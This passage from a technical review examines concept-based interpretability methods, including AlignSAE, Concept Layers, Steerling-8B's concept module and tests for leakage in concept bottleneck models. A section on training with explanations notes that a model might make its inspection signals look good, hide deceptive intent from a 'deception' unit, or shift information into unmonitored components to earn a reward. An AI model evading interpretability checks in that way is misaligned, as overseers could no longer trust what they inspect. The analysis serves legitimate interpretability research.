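### Comparison with an ordinary SAE

Yang and colleagues measured how many features each relation was effectively spread over in AlignSAE and in an SAE of the same size trained without labels. If half of a relation's activity is in one feature and a quarter in each of two others, the effective number is 2.8. The effective number was in the hundreds or thousands for the ordinary SAE and usually close to 1 for AlignSAE.

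The ordinary SAE was probably a weak baseline. The sparsity penalty in the appendix is an average over all the free features, with a weight of 0.001. With 10,000 features, an extra activation of 1 adds only 0.0000001 to the loss, so the penalty did little to limit how many features the SAE used. An SAE with a stronger penalty might have spread the relations across fewer features.

A second measure, the mutual information gap, has a maximum of 1 and compares how much the best and second-best slots reveal about whether a concept is present. AlignSAE scored 0.173 on the six relations and the ordinary SAE 0.000, which the abstract presents as an infinite improvement. The absolute score is more informative. The gap would be about 0.93 if the relations were equally common and each slot were on exactly when its own relation was present. AlignSAE's low score suggests that the right slot responds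 most strongly but the others also respond, which the binding term allows.

### Two-step questions and longer lists

Control was much weaker when a question combined two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?". This task had 20 relations, and Yang and colleagues used 100,000 free features. The correct slot had the strongest activation nearly every time, but only 7.86% of swaps succeeded at the best swap strength. With the ordinary SAE, between 1.5% and 2.7% succeeded.

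Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to the intervention changing only one layer at one position in the text, while the answer depends on information from many earlier positions. Whatever the cause, the failures show that near-perfect binding does not guarantee control.

They also tried a longer list of 91 relations from FB15K, a dataset of facts from the public knowledge base Freebase. The relations include a film's costume designer and a county's seat of government. The right slot was the strongest for 98.7% of training questions and 75.7% of questions with unseen phrasings or people, compared with 1.1% by chance. The two weakest relations had only four and six examples. These results cover binding, not swaps, so it remains unclear whether 91 slots would give as much control as six. Atlas also has far more concepts than this list, in the tens of thousands.

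### Are these the model's own concepts?

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training made the slots match the concepts, and that the match need not reflect how the model itself represents them. For example, someone could label every question about a birth city or an employer as "birth-city-or-employer" and train a slot for it. The slot would probably learn to detect those questions, because a linear classifier can already tell the relations apart, but that would be no reason to think GPT-2 had such a concept.

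In ordinary use, the model also doesn't use the slots, whereas a concept bottleneck model uses its named units to make predictions. Yang and colleagues propose monitoring the slots to check which relation the model is using, but an active slot shows only that information about the relation is present. The successful swaps also show that pushing the model's activations in a certain direction affects its output, but the model might rely on other directions without that intervention.

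### Other autoencoders with named features

At about the same time, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) introduced Guided SAEs in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*. Guided SAEs also use labelled concepts to determine what certain features represent. The group worked with toxic language, writing style and private attributes, which are closer to practical uses than invented biographies. They report that the method made these concepts easier to detect and gave finer control over the model's output with less loss of quality.

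They also proposed a score for how well a single feature captures a concept. Härle and colleagues compute it as

a × (local + global) / 2

where a is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best feature. As *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) explains, the rest of the score depends on how accuracy changes when features are removed or added. The global part is 1 minus the average gain from adding more features. Suppose that one feature detects toxic text with 90% accuracy, and that adding a second, third and fourth raises this to 92%, 94% and 96%. The average gain is 0.04, so the global part is 0.96. With a local part of 0.5, the score would be 0.9 × 1.46 / 2 ≈ 0.66.

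A high score means one feature is nearly enough to detect the concept. It doesn't show that changing the feature would change the output, which is why Yang and colleagues consider their swaps a harder test.

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that in models that process both images and text, most SAE features were hard to interpret, of little use for steering, or both, and the concepts that users wanted were often missing. Kulkarni's method therefore removes the least useful features from a trained SAE and adds a small set of named ones. This improved interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%, on measures introduced in the same paper.

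### Concept Layers

Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, took the stricter approach of sending everything through the named concepts. They get a direction for a concept such as "Economy" without labelled examples, by running its name or a description through the first part of the model and scaling the result to a length of 1. A text's score for the concept is the dot product of its representation with that direction. The concept layer then rebuilds a representation from the scores alone and passes it on.

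Suppose a representation has three numbers, (2, 1, 3), and two concepts have directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The scores are 2 and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The layer rebuilds (2, 1, 0), which has the same two scores. It loses the third number because both concept directions are zero in that position.

Bidusa and Markovitch tested this on a small model that turns sentences into lists of 384 numbers. They used 100 concepts, so the layer could keep at most 100 independent dimensions. To make up for the loss, they froze the part of the model before the new layer and retrained the part after it to imitate the original model's internal representations.

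**Choosing concepts by search.** The concepts come from Wikipedia's category graph, which serves as the ontology. The search starts from broad categories and moves down to narrower ones, measuring how much each category's scores vary across a sample of texts. It favors a subcategory whose scores vary more than its parent's, since such a concept should separate the texts better. The sample can come from one task or from general text.

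The results are uneven. The list for Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses includes "Cuisine", "Pubs" and "Nightlife", but also "Potato museums" and "Entertainment in Chennai". The list for news stories contains "Sports by year", "Sport by year", "Sports by decade" and "Sport by decade". The search evaluates each category's variation separately, so it can add several categories that measure the same thing. It starts from an ontology but uses the relations between categories only as a guide, so the layer ends up with a flat list.

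**Accuracy.** The table shows accuracy on news topics, positive and negative reviews, and types of Wikipedia article, with one concept layer:

| | AG News | Yelp | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.63% | 90.78% | 98.25% |
| General concepts, new classifier | 91.78% | 90.44% | 98.39% |
| Task concepts, new classifier | 91.86% | 90.84% | 98.32% |
| General concepts, original classifier | 90.91% | 87.66% | 98.06% |
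| Task concepts, original classifier | 90.92% | 89.50% | 98.09% |

Accuracy hardly changed with a classifier trained for the new model. Reusing the original classifier lowered accuracy by up to three percentage points, though choosing concepts for the task made this drop smaller on Yelp. The drop matters to a company that wants to replace a model without rebuilding the software around it.

But high accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful, as the image bottlenecks with random strings for concepts showed. The information that passes through this layer depends only on the space that the concept directions span. In the example above, any two different directions whose third number is 0 would also rebuild (2, 1, 0), whatever their names. Testing 100 random directions would show how much the search contributes.

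Bidusa and Markovitch also reduced the "Economy" score for Yelp reviews, to help a user who doesn't mind high prices. The model then classified some negative reviews that complained about prices as positive. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the intervention also changed the classification of reviews that had nothing to do with money.

Such side effects are likely when concepts overlap. In the example with three numbers, halving the second concept's score from 2 to 1 while keeping the first at 2 changes the rebuilt representation from (2, 1, 0) to (2, −0.25, 0). The second number becomes negative, although the person only meant to weaken the concept. This happens because the first concept already contributes 1.2 to the second one's score, so the rest must be −0.2 to bring the score down to 1. With the Yelp list, lowering "Economy" while leaving "Trade" unchanged could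 have a similar effect.

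## Pretraining a language model on named and discovered concepts

AlignSAE and Concept Layers both add names to a model that formed its representations without them. A builder can also train named units with the rest of the model from the start, and include other units for concepts discovered during training. The largest test of this approach is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Guide Labs released in February 2026. It performs reasonably well for the computing power it took, and each of its outputs splits exactly into contributions from concepts. However, the evidence that the concepts will remain a small burden in larger models is weaker than the company suggests, and the names may be wrong even when the split is exact.

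In 2025, Chung-En Sun and colleagues made concept bottleneck large language models by fine-tuning existing models. In the models that generate text, they placed a few named units beside unnamed ones, and trained the unnamed units so that a classifier could not recover the named concepts from them. Otherwise, the unnamed units could also encode those concepts, and changing a named unit could have no effect on the output. Their lists of named concepts were short and specific to a task, such as world, sport, business and technology for news stories. Steerling-8B, by comparison, has about 33,000 named concepts, from the Atlas library, and about 100,000 discovered ones.

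### The concept module

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in several tokens at once within a block. Guide Labs chose this design partly because a concept usually spans several words. The concept module also works in ordinary left-to-right models, and the company tested it in both kinds.

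For each token, the network's last layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h, called the hidden state. An ordinary model passes h to the output head, which gives every possible token y a score h · W_y, where W_y is a list of weights for that token. The concept module sits between the two and rewrites h as

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, adds up the directions of the named concepts, each multiplied by its activation, which is between 0 and 1. The second part, û, does the same for the discovered concepts. The residual ε is whatever is left over, h − k̂ − û. Because the output head only multiplies and adds, each token's score splits in the same way:

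score of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose h is (3, 1) and the weights for the token "court" are (2, 1), which gives a score of 7. If the named concept "law" has an activation of 0.5 and a direction of (2, 2), then k̂ is (1, 1) and contributes 3. If a discovered concept adds (1.5, 0), it also contributes 3. The residual is (0.5, 0) and contributes the remaining 1. The finished model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones for each token, so at most 160 concepts contribute to a score.

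The split is exact whatever the concepts mean, because the residual makes up any difference. If the direction for "law" were (−2, 0), the contributions would be −2, 3 and 6, which also add up to 7. When the model runs normally with the residual in place, h̄ always equals h, so the output head receives the same numbers as it would without the module. Whether the concepts matter and fit their names depends on training. For example, dropout randomly removes part of the residual during training so that the model can't rely on it too heavily.

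Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described an earlier version of the module that had no residual and passed on only k̂ + û. They found that models with this module learned almost as well as models without it. But when Guide Labs later removed the residual from a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore keeps the residual.

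A change to the discovered concepts may explain the difference. To save memory, the later design builds all the discovered directions from the same 256 basic directions, which makes their table about 15 times smaller. The 101,196 discovered concepts can therefore span at most 256 of the 4,096 dimensions, and something else has to represent the rest. In the company's test, this change lowered the concepts' share of predictions from about 90% to 80% without reducing capability.

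It also weakens Guide Labs' claim that the module avoids superposition by construction, because about 100,000 features share 256 dimensions. The module's advantage is that the directions are parameters of the model, so nobody has to search for them.

### Training the named concepts

The model trains on four losses at once. The ordinary language-modelling loss measures how well the model predicts hidden tokens from h̄. The other three are meant to give the named and discovered concepts separate roles.

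The concept loss has to deal with labels that cover a whole chunk of text. A label might state that a passage mentions law without marking the words that do. The module therefore combines the activations k₁, k₂, … of a concept at each token into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

For a chunk of three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.784. If the label is "present", the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.784 ≈ 0.24. If it is "absent", the loss is −ln 0.216 ≈ 1.53.

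One strong activation anywhere in the chunk satisfies this loss, which suits a concept that appears in a single phrase. But many weak activations also satisfy it. In a chunk of 150 tokens, an activation of 0.01 at every token gives a probability of 0.78, even though no token is clearly about the concept. The formula also treats every unlabelled concept as absent. Ismail and colleagues say a missing label should count as unknown, so the loss probably penalises some correct detections.

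The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to represent the part of the hidden state that the labelled concepts leave out. It subtracts the directions of all the concepts labelled as present from the hidden state, and penalises the squared difference between û and the remainder. In the example above, if "law" were labelled as present, the loss would subtract the full direction (2, 2) from (3, 1), so the target for û would be (1, −1).

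The independence loss discourages the discovered concepts from duplicating the named ones. Like AlignSAE's decorrelation term, it penalises covariance, here between the numbers in k̂ and those in û. Covariance measures only linear relationships. For example, if a number in k̂ is equally often −1, 0 and 1, and a number in û is its square, their covariance is zero even though the first determines the second.

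### Substituting the true labels

Early in training, the model guesses poorly which concepts are present, so Guide Labs replaces its guesses with the labels before computing h̄. It does this every time at first, then half the time from midway through pretraining. The rate falls to zero in mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data. Guide Labs also replaces û with its target from the reconstruction loss, following a similar schedule.

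Substituting the labels for the model's own activations also helps keep each concept matched to its name. If the output head received the activations, the language-modelling loss could train them to carry any information that helps predict words, even if it had nothing to do with the label. The labels are fixed, so the loss cannot change them.

To test this, Guide Labs trained two models of about 1.5 billion parameters. In one, the substitution rate stopped falling at 50%, and in the other it fell to zero during pretraining. A language model then rated from 1 to 5 how well the tokens each concept promotes match its name. The average reached about 3.7 in the first model and stalled near 2.6 in the second, though both models predicted text equally well. This is some of the best evidence that training with labels changes what the named directions mean. A builder who measured only how well the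 models predict text would not notice the difference.

### How much the concepts contribute

When it released the model, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reported that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. The later paper gives 87.6%. The formula is

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

For "court" in the example, the headline figure is (3 + 3)/7 ≈ 86%. It would also be 86% if the named concepts contributed 0.1 and the discovered ones 5.9. Because the figure counts both kinds together, it puts no lower limit on the share that comes from concepts named in advance. That share matters more than the combined figure to someone who wants a model to work through an ontology.

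The formula also ignores signs. If the named concepts contribute 10, the discovered ones −9 and the residual 1, the formula attributes 95% of the score to the concept module, even though the total is only 2 and half of it comes from the residual.

Removing the residual from the finished model is a more direct test. Guide Labs found that this had little effect on several benchmarks, which supports the claim that the concept module carries most of the information needed for those tests. The result is harder to reconcile with the large loss of capability when the company trained a model without a residual. Perhaps the residual matters more during training than afterwards, or perhaps multiple-choice benchmarks need less information than writing text does.

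### Discovered concepts

Guide Labs settled on three discovered concepts for every named one. Using five did not measurably improve capability or interpretability. To name a discovered concept, researchers compute which tokens its direction promotes most and look for a common theme.

An ontologist would be unlikely to list some of the discovered concepts. Guide Labs found one for typing errors, another for broken Unicode characters, and others that separate numbers written as words from numbers written as digits. Discovered concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 for coherence, and named ones between 0.35 and 0.45, on a measure computed from the model's own directions. A language model that looked at the top tokens rated both kinds as about equally crisp. The named concepts thus seem somewhat more coherent, but the discovered ones are not just noise. Judgements based on top tokens can't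 establish much more, because they ignore the passages in which a concept is active.

### The cost as models grow

Developers might accept named concepts that made a model slightly worse at every size, but if the penalty grew with the model, the concepts would be useless for large models, where interpretability matters most. Guide Labs therefore trained left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For each of these four families, it fitted the lowest loss L reachable with an amount of computation C to a power law, L = aCᵅ. A more negative α means the loss falls faster as computation increases.

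| Family | α (90% interval) | Fall in loss with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 13% |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 15% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 11% |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.074 to −0.070) | 15% |

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* concludes that the concepts reduce performance by a small amount that stays the same as models scale. But in the fits for both pairs, the models with concepts improve faster, and the intervals do not overlap. If the fitted trends continued, the models with concepts would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

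That is probably an artefact, as Guide Labs partly acknowledges. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the concept module handicaps the smallest models most. It accounts for 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter network, 55% at 85 million, 12% at 1.5 billion and 4% in Steerling-8B. The module grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while the rest of the network grows with the square of that length and with the number of layers. The handicap therefore shrinks as models get larger, which makes the curve look steeper than it would if the list were sized to suit each model.

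The estimated floors, the losses that the models would approach with unlimited computation, suggest the same problem. The floor is 1.86 for ordinary left-to-right models and 1.19 for those with concepts. A floor is supposed to reflect how unpredictable the text is, and both families learned from the same text, so adding concepts should not lower it.

The experiments also cover a narrower range of compute than "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The fitted runs used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3.09 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², roughly 250 times as much as the largest of them, but it has no matching model without concepts. Its loss can be used to test whether the fitted curve continues, but not to measure how much the concepts raise the loss at that size.

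A fit that included a floor extrapolated fairly well, predicting a loss of 2.61 when the actual loss was 2.72. The simple power law predicted 2.25, which confirms that the steep slopes in the table don't last. These results make a rapidly growing penalty unlikely over the range tested. To show that the penalty doesn't grow, Guide Labs would need pairs of larger models, preferably with a concept list that grows with the model.

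### Comparison with other models

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, mostly from 2023 and 2024. The six models took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 10% below their average.

| Model | Training compute | Five general tests | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 61.8 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | About 2× | 64.0 | 48.2 |
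| DeepSeek 7B | About 2× | 64.3 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2× | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5× | 70.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | About 16× | 71.1 | 60.0 |

The sixth model, OLMo 2 7B, had the highest overall average, at 67.3%. Steerling-8B beat LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall only because of the two mathematics tests. On one of them, GSM8K, it answered 44.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 13.1% for LLaMA2 and 17.4% for DeepSeek. Mid-training on data rich in mathematics had raised its score from 14.0%. LLaDA, the other diffusion model, used about twice as much computation and did much better.

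Problems unrelated to the concepts also held Steerling-8B back. In pretraining, Guide Labs gradually hid more and more of each text, until the model had too little context to learn from. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, peaked near the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. Mid-training with less hidden text repaired this. The comparison therefore shows that a model with named concepts can compete with older models, but not how much of the remaining gap the concepts cause.

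### Whether larger models are more interpretable

Guide Labs also claims that interpretability improves with scale. It used small diffusion models to forecast four measures for Steerling-8B:

| Measure | Better if | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and discovered concepts | Lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Share of predictions from the concept module | Higher | 91.9% | 87.6% |
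| Match between promoted tokens and names (1–5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

Among the small models, all four measures improved with more computation, though with a lot of scatter. But the improvement seems to slow down early. In the substitution test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 3.7 for the match with names after at most 30 billion tokens, while Steerling-8B scored 3.77 after 1.35 trillion. The overlap measure got much worse in the last third of Steerling-8B's pretraining.

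The detection error looks tiny partly because nearly all concepts are absent from any given chunk. Suppose 10 of the 33,732 concepts are present. A detector that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 10/33,732 would have an average error of about 0.0027, not far above 0.002. The AUC is more informative, because such a detector would score only 50%, compared with the 96.2% that Guide Labs reports.

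Even this figure allows many false alarms. If it holds within each chunk, an average of 3.8% of the absent concepts, or nearly 1,300, would rank above a concept that is present, though a few badly missed concepts could account for much of that average. Ismail and colleagues also used an AUC and found that detection stayed flat across model sizes, so whether detection improves with scale depends on the measure.

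### Steering by concept

If the model uses a direction for "law" to write about law, adding that direction to its hidden states should make it write about law. Nguyen (2026) tested this in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* on 100 concepts, with 20 prompts each. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. Adding the concept's direction raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

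*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also includes a comparison in which the researchers put the concept's name and description in the prompt. This test used 72 concepts. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, after pretraining | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
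| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced worse text. Even after mid-training, steering's combined score was no better than prompting's score before mid-training. For about a third of the concepts, the pretrained model's own unit for the concept never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers added its direction.

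Guide Labs explains that training had never included such an intervention. This failure is possible because each named concept has two separate sets of weights, one that detects the concept in the hidden state and one that supplies the direction that k̂ adds. Pretraining does not require the detector to respond to that direction. The company therefore added short phases to mid-training in which it injected a concept and rewarded the model for activating the matching unit and for favouring words typical of the concept. In a comparison on 10 billion tokens, these phases raised the concept score slightly, from 1.208 to 1.244, and the quality score more, from 0.989 to 1.139.

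Suppressing a concept can make other tokens more likely, because each concept's direction raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. When Guide Labs subtracted the direction for academic and commercial publishing, words such as "Penguin" became less likely, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Guide Labs fixed this by subtracting the concept's contribution only from tokens whose scores it raises.

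### The objection to training on explanations

In *simulus shortform*, the forum user simulus compared Steerling-8B to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training an AI system on the same signals that people use to inspect it. This risks teaching the system to make the signals look good. Simulus suggested that Steerling-8B's units might match their labels without affecting what the model does.

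The architecture partly addresses this. Steerling-8B's concept activations enter the sum that determines every token's score, whereas an extra output that reported "law" could be accurate and have no effect. In the "court" example, switching off "law" lowers the score by exactly 3. The effect is known in advance, though it may be small, and the discovered concepts or the residual may carry the same information.

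This guarantee covers only the last step. The 32 layers that compute whether "law" should be active are as opaque as those of any other model. A unit could also have exactly the effect the sum predicts and still carry information its name doesn't cover. Guide Labs makes the same distinction, using the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender.

The concept loss is also a mild form of the forbidden technique. It rewards the model for detecting what a text is about, which creates no incentive to hide information. But the labels describe the topic and tone of the training text, so a unit for "deception" would learn to detect text about deception, and might not respond when the model itself was being deceptive. The objection would be much stronger if developers penalized the model for activating unwanted concepts. Guide Labs suggests a similar method for future work, where the reward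 depends on the concepts a model uses to reach a decision. A model could then earn the reward by moving the same information into its discovered concepts or its residual.

### Pretraining without a human list

Other researchers have used concepts in pretraining without writing an ontology for general text. Some work in a field where experts already have a list of concepts. Aya Ismail and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with units for known properties of proteins. Biologists can measure or compute many of these properties, so the labels are less open to interpretation than a topic such as "law".

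CoCoMix, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2025, uses only discovered concepts. They took features from a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 and selected the ones that most influenced its next-token predictions. They then trained a new model to predict these features as well as the next token, and fed the predicted features back into the model as extra vectors between the tokens. Their largest model, with 1.38 billion parameters, matched the performance of an ordinarily trained model with 21.5% fewer training tokens, although processing the extra vectors adds computation.

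This suggests that concepts can make pretraining more efficient even if no person chose them. So if Steerling-8B had learned faster than an ordinary model, the cause might have been the extra targets to predict rather than the human meaning of its 33,000 names. CoCoMix can't separate these explanations either, because it includes no human-chosen list for comparison. Its concepts also have the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, including features that change with the random seed, and a person still has to work out what each concept means.

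## Testing whether a named unit means what its name says

A named unit can predict its concept accurately and still carry other information, respond to the wrong part of an image, or have no effect on the output. Each fault needs its own test. For a unit called "striped" in a network that identifies birds, a builder could run these six in order:

| Step | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the unit with labels on new images | It misses stripes or reports them where there are none |
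| 2 | Predict the species from the unit's value, then from the true label | The value reveals more than the label |
| 3 | Cover the striped part of the bird, then another part | The unit changes about as much in both cases |
| 4 | Set the unit by hand | The output does not change as stripes should change it |
| 5 | Remove the named units, then the residual channel | Predictions stay the same without the named units |
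| 6 | Train the same network with meaningless names | It is just as accurate |

### Accuracy on new images

As with Steerling-8B's detection error, a high score can mean little if the concept is rare. The AUC avoids this problem, but it still depends on which images the builder uses.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used two collections of labelled photographs to find directions for 32 concepts in one scene-recognition network, with each collection giving its own direction for each concept. The directions detected their concepts well, with an average AUC above 85%. But the two directions for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. The researchers suspect that differences between the collections caused this. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the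 other. A builder should therefore also test a unit on images from a collection not used in training.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are often harder to recognise than the classes they are supposed to explain. The median precision score, adjusted for how rare each label is, was 2.3% for the bird concepts and 65.9% for the bird species. A network that recognises the species more easily than the beak shape may be inferring the beak shape from the species. The comparison favours the species, though, because the concept scores came from simple classifiers added to a general image network.

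### Leakage

Suppose two species are both striped, and the "striped" unit has a value of 0.95 for species A and 0.85 for species B. Both values round to 1, so the unit's accuracy is perfect. But later layers can use a threshold of 0.90 to tell the species apart, which they couldn't do if the unit only encoded whether an animal is striped.

Joint training minimises L_Y + λL_C, which can favour this leakage. The concept loss is −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051 for A and −ln 0.85 ≈ 0.163 for B, averaging 0.107. If nothing else in the bottleneck distinguishes the species, the lowest possible task loss without leakage is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and leakage can bring it close to 0. Leakage therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ is below 0.693/0.107 ≈ 6.5. A larger λ narrows the gap between the two values but need not close it. Values of 0.99 and 0.98 have an average concept loss of only 0.015, so they would lower the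 total loss for λ up to about 46, provided that the later layers can amplify the difference.

Rounding the values before passing them on removes the advantage. It also makes the accuracy test more informative, because the unit could then separate the species only by giving one of them the value for "no stripes", which the test would count as an error.

Leakage can occur even when the concept units and the network that uses them are trained separately. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained two units to detect handwritten fours and fives, then froze them. A second network used the units' values to decide whether a digit was odd or even. The images it was given included no fours or fives, so the true labels were always "no", and a network given those labels could only guess. The second network was right 69% of the time.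 The value of the "four" unit, for example, depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "four" and "not four", so it also reflects how much other digits look like a four.

A missing concept makes leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers, x, y and z, and trained a model to predict whether at least two were positive. The model had units for the signs of x and y only. If both are positive the answer is yes, if neither is positive it is no, and if only one is positive it depends on z. The true signs of x and y therefore allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and the sign of z could be predicted from either unit alone with an AUC of about 0.75.

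Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same effect in the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts at a time, and compared them with a model that received the true concept values. The table gives the error in the predicted grade, averaged over the ten one-concept models in the first column:

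| | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained unit named after one feature of the knee predicted the grade much better than perfect knowledge of that feature would allow, so the unit must also have carried information from elsewhere in the X-ray.

**Measuring it.** Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. For a true concept C, its unit's value Ĉ and the answer Y, leakage from the task is the excess

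I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)

In the example of the two species, the true label is the same for both, so it gives 0 bits of information about which species it is. The unit's value identifies the species, which gives 1 bit, so the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A second score measures in the same way how much information units carry about each other's concepts. Parisini and colleagues report that the two scores predict how models respond to corrections much better than earlier measures did.

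The mutual information has to be estimated, usually by training a classifier. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the estimate can depend on the choice of classifier. Another score, from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), compares how well the learned and the true concept values predict the answer, starting with the concepts least related to it. This score would expose a unit named "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team, one of the paper's examples.

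A low task leakage score can mean that a model bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* reports scores of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for a model called ECBM, with one training run each. ECBM scores close to zero because it predicts the answer directly from the image.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding as a way to remove the extra information from a unit. It used artificial data whose concepts were useless for the task by design, so accuracy should have been about 50%. Accuracy was high with unrounded values and fell to about 50% with rounded ones. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a training penalty on any information in a unit beyond its concept. In the bird example, this would push 0.95 and 0.85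 towards the same value.

Removing leakage increases error more when the concept list is less complete. Independent training, which gives the concept units no training signal from the answer, raised the error on the knee data from 0.47 to 0.68 with one concept, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 with all ten. On the bird data, it raised the error by about four percentage points in Koh and colleagues' tests.

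Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is benign. Concept lists used in practice are nearly always incomplete, and a model that has to identify reptiles without the concept "scales" will do badly unless the missing information leaks through. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that leaky models can still respond well to corrections if training also minimises the task loss when every concept has its true value.

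The usual objection to leakage is that people can no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. That seems wrong for a strict bottleneck, whose concept values account for every prediction it makes, even if it predicts badly. In an example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, and its "tumour grade" unit might also encode signs that the cancer has spread. A doctor who corrected the grade would unknowingly change that information too. Benign leakage may be acceptable in a model that people only consult, but it is harder to defend in one that they are supposed to correct.

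### Whether the unit responds to the right place

Suppose 95% of the birds in a collection have tails the same colour as their backs. A unit named "tail colour" can then predict tail colour with 95% accuracy by using only the colour of the back. It will be wrong about the remaining birds, and its name is misleading even when its output is correct.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested whether a unit depends on the part of a photograph that its concept refers to. They blacked out that part, then a part belonging to an unrelated concept, and measured how much the unit's value changed on a scale from 0 to 1. In bird photographs, the average change was 0.113 for the relevant part and 0.107 for the irrelevant one. With a bird's tail covered, the model still reported the tail's colour, apparently inferring it from the head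 and body. In photographs of everyday objects, the changes were 0.144 and 0.095, so those units depended somewhat more on the relevant part.

The labels probably explain much of the result on the birds. Every bird of a species has the same labels, so training rewards a model for guessing the tail's labels from the rest of the bird.

Raman and colleagues see some promise in newer designs, whose units changed less when an irrelevant part was covered. But on the birds, these units also changed less when the relevant part was covered. For concept embedding models, the two figures were 0.035 and 0.034. Since the units barely reacted even to losing the relevant part, their weaker reaction to irrelevant parts does not mean they had become more local.

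A stricter test is to search for the change outside the relevant region that alters the unit most. Raman and colleagues applied it to artificial images in which each position held a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so one shape gave no clue about another. Every network identified the shapes perfectly, yet changes elsewhere in the image could shift a unit's value by at least 0.4 on average, and by over 0.9 in the deepest networks. Such changes can produce images unlike any the network would receive in use, so the covering test is a better guide to ordinary behaviour. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made units less sensitive to the rest of the image.

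Heat maps of influential pixels are a quicker check. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the map for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg. They caution that these mapping methods may not suit concept bottlenecks, and covering the pixels is a more direct test.

### Setting and removing units

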